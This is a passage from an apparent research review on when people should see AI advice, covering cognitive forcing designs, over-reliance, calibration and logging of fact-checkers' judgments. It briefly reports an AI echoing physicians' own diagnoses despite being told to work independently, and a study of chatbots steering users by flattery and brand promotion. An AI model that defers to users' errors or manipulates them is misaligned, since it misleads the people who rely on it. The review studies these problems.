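In the strongest recent test, a randomized trial called *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Physicians in the human-first group formed their answers using Google, PubMed or a medical reference site before they consulted the AI, which is much closer to how a fact-checker works than glancing at a list of facts about a student.

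Physicians scored 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the human-first group. The three-point difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The human-first group scored 75% before seeing the AI's output, so both orders helped. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group led by 8.9 points (p = .026). That was a secondary result, and the researchers randomized whole sessions of up to five people, so the p-value is somewhat less reliable than it looks. The AI-first group averaged 631 seconds a case and the human-first group 688, but this difference was not significant.

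These physicians revised their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. After consulting the AI, the human-first group improved its score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The AI was supposed to compare the two analyses and criticize both, and physicians had to decide whether to revise or keep each answer. Radiologists who saw a red triangle were given no argument against their first reading. So people's attachment to a first answer may depend a good deal on how the AI presents its disagreement.

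The trial also found a problem that older image-reading systems don't have. Physicians in the human-first group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Although the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't been given any answers. It seems to have anchored on the physician's answers. When an AI repeats a person's mistake, the mistake goes uncorrected and looks confirmed. In the 2026 journal version, Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory. They did not report results separately for cases the AI got right and wrong, so the trial can't show which order better protected physicians from the AI's errors.

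*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* supports the human-first order. Physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases, and received AI advice after their first diagnosis, from the start, or not at all. They did best when the advice came after their first diagnosis, and were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Their spoken reasoning showed that they processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. Thinking aloud may have made them more careful, so a radiologist working silently through 33 findings might not get the same benefit.

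*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) also tested both orders with the same clinicians, who were diagnosing prostate cancer from scans. But before the AI-first round, the clinicians learned how well they and the AI had performed, so any change could come from that feedback instead of the order.

### What would have to hold in fact-checking

A student's record takes seconds to read, while the Google DeepMind raters needed about four minutes per sentence. Fifteen extra seconds won't help a checker who hasn't opened a source yet. Extra time can reduce anchoring only if it is long enough for a search and the search turns up something the AI missed or misread. The second student experiment gave people three facts that the AI lacked. A checker who reads the same pages as the AI may not have that advantage.

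The first judgment must also rest on real work. If checkers enter a quick guess to get to the AI's verdict, a human-first workflow gives them an answer to defend but no evidence to question the AI with. Searching for several minutes gives them evidence, but may also make them more reluctant to give up their answer, and online fact-checkers already trust their own searches too much. Paid online workers have less professional pride at stake than senior physicians, so they may revise their answers more readily.

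What checkers see next also matters, because a flag or a percentage shows only that the AI disagrees, whereas a quoted passage can give them a source they overlooked. The AI should complete its check without seeing the checker's answer, or the second opinion won't be independent.

The better order depends on how often the AI is right. In the X-ray study, on the findings with the most reliable labels, answering first gained about four points where the AI was wrong and lost about two where it was right. Those differences are very uncertain, but at face value they imply that answering first is better only when the AI is right less than 67% of the time. On the X-rays, the AI was right far more often than that. On the Google DeepMind team's low-confidence sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, so answering first would be slightly better there if people responded the same way.

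## Requiring a first judgment, a request or a wait before the AI's answer

A designer can make people think for themselves before they see an AI's answer, for example by asking radiologists to read an X-ray first. A designer can also put the answer behind a button or make people wait for it. Such measures interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of a decision, and psychologists call them cognitive forcing functions. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Most of the experiments in this section study meals, incomes or house prices rather than factual claims.

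### A first answer, a button or thirty seconds

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three measures on 199 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, making each choice from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and listed its four best replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour match for each. On 25% of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing an ingredient that contained few.

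Two of the displays showed the suggestion at once, and one of these added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs showed it later. In one, people answered first and could then revise. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while shown a message that the AI was processing the image. Another version had no AI. Each person worked with two different versions.

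The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The first column is calculated from the other two.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | About 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | About 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion after a first answer, a click or a wait | About 67% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% of wrong suggestions followed, when people saw them immediately, to 48% (p = .003). But people with no AI were right on 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

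The forcing designs made no detectable difference to overall accuracy, which stayed well below the AI's own 75%. By the break-even formula, forcing does better than showing the suggestion at once when the AI is right less than 19 / (19 + 5), or about 79%, of the time. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, people with the forcing designs scored 33% overall and those who saw the suggestion at once scored 35%. The break-even accuracy then falls to about 56%. Both estimates depend on small differences that could be due to chance.

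These results pool the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs and published no separate figures for them, so a designer can't tell from this experiment whether requiring a first answer works better than making people click a button to see the AI's answer or wait for it.

The task suited forcing in two ways. People could see the whole meal during the wait, so they could work out an answer in 30 seconds, whereas a fact-checker would barely have time for one search. Also, unlike the Google DeepMind checker, the simulated AI made its errors on meals that unassisted people found slightly easier than the rest, which matters because thinking longer helps people less when they would have been wrong anyway.

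### Who benefits, and who objects

The paper's abstract reports a trade-off, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The direct comparison shows a weaker trade-off. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate displays (2.95 against 2.64), but their ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system often did not differ significantly.

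The stronger claim is based on correlations. People who did better when the AI was wrong trusted the AI less and liked the system less. We would expect that from anyone who had noticed the AI's mistakes, whatever the display.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants into high and low groups at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredients from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. When the replacement also had to be right, the share rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, and only the high group's gain was significant.

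The researchers conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy thinking. That may be true, but the paper reports no direct test of whether the two groups' gains differ, and the gains on the first choice were nearly equal.

The high group trusted the AI less with the forcing designs than with the immediate displays (3.56 versus 3.89) and was less willing to use the system (3.44 versus 3.75). The low group's ratings did not change significantly. If an employer asks checkers which screen they prefer, most of the complaints may therefore come from the people the forcing designs help.

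### An explanation without a recommendation

If forcing makes people think about the AI's reasons, they should remember some of them afterwards. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with a nutrition quiz. Participants decided which of two meals contained more carbohydrates, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned.

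The researchers tested three kinds of help in separate experiments. In the first, 251 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. In the second, 268 people answered on their own before seeing both. In the third, 221 people saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it supported. The simulated AI was always right, though participants were told that it was right "most of the time but not always".

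Learning was the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first and third questions:

learning = (later accuracy − earlier accuracy) / (1 − earlier accuracy)

Someone whose accuracy rose from 50% to 70% would score 0.4. If accuracy fell, the researchers divided the loss by the earlier accuracy instead. For comparison, the same people also answered some questions without the AI. After some of these questions they learned only whether they were right, and after others they also read the explanation.

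| Help from the AI | With this help | Told only "right" or "wrong" | Also given the explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while the help was on the screen. But only the explanation on its own helped them learn more than hearing "right" or "wrong" did (p < .001). Answering first produced no detectable extra learning. A replication of the explanation-only experiment with 270 or 300 people (the paper gives both numbers) confirmed its results.

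The comparison between answering first and seeing only the explanation is less reliable because the two were tested in different experiments with different participants. The green arrows on the screen may also have mattered, since they pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer in the other two versions.

Still, the contrast has a plausible explanation. A person told that avocados are rich in fat has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion, while a person who has already answered only has to check whether the AI's recommendation matches. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that a human-first workflow may reduce over-reliance by making people trust their own judgment more, rather than by making them weigh the AI's reasons. This would fit the radiologists who read their X-rays first, since they rarely revised a judgment that conflicted with the AI.

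The explanation-only version closely resembles the evidence-only display, because people get relevant facts and no answer. But its single fact always pointed to the right meal, while search results and quotations can conflict or mislead. Because the AI was never wrong, the study also can't show whether hiding its recommendation reduces over-reliance. And people could do well on the quiz by remembering a fact for a few minutes. Fact-checkers would benefit more from getting better at searching and judging sources, which the quiz did not measure.

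### Asking first only when the person is likelier to be right

Requiring a first judgment on every item takes effort from people even when the AI is much more likely to be right. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to require one only when the person was more likely than the AI to be right. Participants used short profiles of Americans to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 70% of the profiles in the test.

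To estimate each participant's chances of judging a profile correctly, the researchers first had them judge 20 profiles alone. Software turned these answers into a set of simple rules, which the participant could correct. For each new profile, the software applied the rules to similar profiles whose correct answers were known. If the rules did well on those, it rated the participant as likely to do well on the new one. In a trial with 30 people, the corrected rules predicted about 81% of their later answers.

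In the main experiment, 289 people judged another 20 profiles.

| Shown to the participant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence score | 72.0% |
| AI's answer, with the estimated chances of the person and the AI | 75.8% |
| AI's answer after a first judgment if the person was likelier to be right, otherwise at once | 76.7% |
| AI's explanation always, its answer only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

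People using any of the three new designs did better than either the AI alone or unassisted people, a small case of complementarity. Only the design that changed the order led to significantly higher accuracy than the ordinary display with a confidence score (p = .027). For the other two, p was .078. Changing the order and hiding the answers both reduced agreement with the AI when it was wrong, without detectably reducing agreement when it was right.

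The experiment had no group that always answered first, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right moments and how much from having people answer first on some of the profiles.

Hiding the answer also had a drawback. When the AI was right but had low confidence, people in that group did worse than those who always saw its answer and score (p = .032). Ma and colleagues think people who often got no recommendation stopped relying on the AI even when it gave one. People found the changing order more complex than the ordinary display, and 46% said it had little influence on how they decided. The researchers also warn that someone whose first answer matches the AI's may become very sure of it, even when both are wrong.

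Income profiles suit this method because they all list the same few attributes, so software can easily find similar ones. Factual claims are much less uniform. An organisation could still track how each checker does on medical, sporting or political claims, but such broad categories would predict success on a particular claim less well.

### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

Agarwal and colleagues found that online fact-checkers lost more accuracy through overconfidence in their own searches than through their response to the AI. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to correct people's self-confidence directly, again with income profiles. They measured its accuracy with the expected calibration error:

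ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here the N judgments are grouped by stated confidence, n_b is the number in group b, and the other two terms are the group's actual accuracy and average stated confidence. Suppose a checker is 90% sure of ten answers and gets seven right, and is 60% sure of ten others and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, and the groups are the same size, so the error is the average of the two gaps, 10 points.

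In a first study of 94 people, those with a larger error tended to both under-rely (ρ = .40) and over-rely (ρ = .34) on the AI more. A second study, with 241 people and no AI, compared three remedies. One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong, another placed bets on their answers, and the third judged 20 practice profiles with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. Explaining why they might be wrong and getting feedback each improved people's calibration, but betting did not. Having to explain also made the task feel harder.

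The third study tested the feedback with an AI that was right 75% of the time. All 117 participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and confidence score and could revise their own answer. Those who had received feedback made fewer errors where the AI was right, so they under-relied on it less. Their over-reliance did not fall significantly, and their accuracy did not improve significantly on the profiles where they had first disagreed with the AI.

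People's first answers suggest why. After the feedback session, they were right on 78% of the profiles before they saw the AI's answer, and seeing it did not significantly raise their accuracy. The session had given them 20 extra profiles with the correct answers, so they may have become better at predicting incomes. A control group with the same practice but no information about its own confidence would have distinguished between the two explanations.

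People who had received feedback also more often chose the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's. This is sensible on average, but they made more errors than the control group when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Good calibration makes such cases less common but does not eliminate them.

### Evidence for and against every possible answer

Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that designers stop building decision aids around a recommendation. In his alternative, evaluative AI, a person considers the possible answers and the AI supplies evidence for and against each. Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Their 302 participants judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high.

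Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. The AI calculated how strongly each feature supported each price level:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price level) / P(feature | the other levels)]

Suppose 40% of low-priced houses are poorly built, compared with 10% of the others. The ratio is 4, so the weight is positive and poor construction supports "low". A feature equally common in both groups would have a weight of zero, and one rarer in low-priced houses would count against "low". If the features are treated as independent, adding up their weights gives the total support for a price level.

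One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence on all three price levels. The AI's predictions were wrong for half of the houses.

| Shown to the participant | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
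| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three price levels | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who is 80% sure scores 0.04 if they are right and 0.64 if they are wrong. People who saw evidence on all three levels scored significantly better than both other groups, and every group took about 18 minutes.

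Compared with the ordinary recommendation, they agreed with the AI's errors about 21 percentage points less often and rejected its correct predictions about 7 points more often. With three price levels, someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer can still choose the other wrong one. If everyone who avoided it had found the right price, this display and the ordinary recommendation would lead to equally many correct answers when the AI was right about 76% of the time. That break-even accuracy would be lower if some of them had chosen the other wrong price. The AI in this test was right only half the time, which favoured this display.

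No group worked without the AI. The 53% agreement with its errors therefore includes mistakes that people would have made on their own.

Showing the evidence for the prediction but not the prediction itself worked badly. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their decisions in writing, and those who saw this display often ignored the evidence and relied on what they knew about houses. Le and colleagues think people struggled because they couldn't tell which price the evidence referred to. In the nutrition quiz, the connection between avocados and fat was obvious. Evidence without a verdict seems to need labels showing what each item supports.

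Showing evidence on every answer did not protect people when the evidence was misleading. All the participants chose "medium" for one house in the high price range, after seeing only favourable evidence on "medium" and strongly negative evidence on "high".

The display resembles the two opposed fact-checks at Google DeepMind, which gave no detectable benefit over no AI help. One possible reason the results differ is that people can take in a short list of weighted features much faster than two complete arguments. Calculating a weight is also much harder for a passage of text than for the age of a house.

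### Failures in other settings

Forcing does not always reduce the AI's influence. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes in one sentence an experiment with 373 participants that tested three forcing designs on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The paper doesn't name the designs or give effect sizes, so it is unclear whether forcing had no effect or one too small to detect. Still, the experiment suggests that a result about replacing pasta or rice may not hold in psychiatry.

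Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from forcing in their experiment on manipulation by chatbots. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example through flattery or by promoting a brand. Without any warning, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them toward. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7% (p = .004). When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other results. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that writing a response made the warning less effective, but it gives no reason to require one.

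### First judgments about news items

*How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis from Leiden University, comes closer to fact-checking. People judged whether short news-style items were true or false before and after seeing AI advice, except for one group that got no advice. Another group saw only the AI's prediction. The other three groups also saw which words had influenced the prediction, either all at once, one after another, or one after another with a cue meant to discourage reliance on wrong advice.

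The AI's help did not improve overall accuracy. People's final answers agreed with about 61% of the wrong predictions, whether they saw the prediction alone or with all the influential words marked at once. When the words appeared one at a time, fewer people moved towards wrong predictions, but people may also have made less use of right ones. The statistical evidence for these differences was weak.

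The thesis deserves less weight than the larger experiments because it is student work with few wrong predictions per condition. It also can't show whether answering first protects people, because every group answered first. The larger experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, in which crowdworkers and journalists rated news articles, has the same limitation. The direct comparisons described so far between answering before and after seeing the AI's answer come from X-rays and patient cases. The meal experiment adds a comparison, but it pools answering first with two other designs.

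### One claim, two recorded judgments

Suppose a checker has to judge the claim that Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to go round the Sun. The checker finds a page that lists a day on Venus as 117 Earth days and a year as 225. They record "false" with 70% confidence.

The AI then shows its verdict, "true", with a confidence score of 90% and a quotation saying that Venus takes 243 Earth days to rotate. The checker returns to the first page and finds that 117 days is the time from one sunrise to the next. This is shorter than a full rotation because Venus rotates in the opposite direction to its orbit. They change their answer to "true", with 90% confidence.

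If the organisation stored only the final answer, it couldn't tell this item from one where the checker knew the answer all along or copied the AI's verdict without reading anything. When the log contains both judgments and the AI's verdict, the organisation can see that the AI's help corrected a mistake. If the log also listed the pages the checker opened, the organisation could see that the checker did some reading before making the correction.

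The log becomes more useful over many claims. The next table shows the invented verdict group introduced at the start, whose final judgments were right on 78 of 100 claims, and adds first judgments that such a group might have made.

| Before the revision | Claims | Switched to the AI's verdict | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker and AI both right | 60 | – | 60 |
| Checker wrong, AI right | 20 | 12 | 12 |
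| Checker right, AI wrong | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Checker and AI both wrong | 8 | – | 0 |

The final answers alone show that the checkers ended up agreeing with 14 of the AI's 20 errors. The log shows that they had made eight of these mistakes before seeing the AI's answer and switched to the AI's wrong answer in the other six cases. It also shows that they accepted the AI's correction 60% of the time when they were wrong (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer 50% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance).

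The checkers therefore switched only slightly more often when the AI was right (60%) than when it was wrong (50%). They would have had 80 correct answers if they had always switched, 72 if they had never switched, and 92 if they had always known whom to believe. The remaining eight claims need better evidence, because neither the checker nor the AI had the right answer.

An organisation could also use the first judgments to measure how well its checkers' confidence matches their accuracy before the AI influences them, and to find topics on which they tend to beat the AI. It could combine the first judgments with the AI's answers by formula, though Agarwal and colleagues gained little from combining the AI's probability with reports that people made after seeing it.

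All of this requires reliable correct answers for at least a sample of claims. If people entered quick guesses as their first judgments, the AI's help would look more valuable than it is. To measure how often people change their minds without help, the organisation could withhold the AI's verdict on a small random share of claims and still ask people to reconsider.

An organisation can't tell from even a careful log whether asking for a first judgment improved the final one. To find out, it would have to show the AI's verdict immediately on another random share of claims, then compare the accuracy of final judgments between the two groups.
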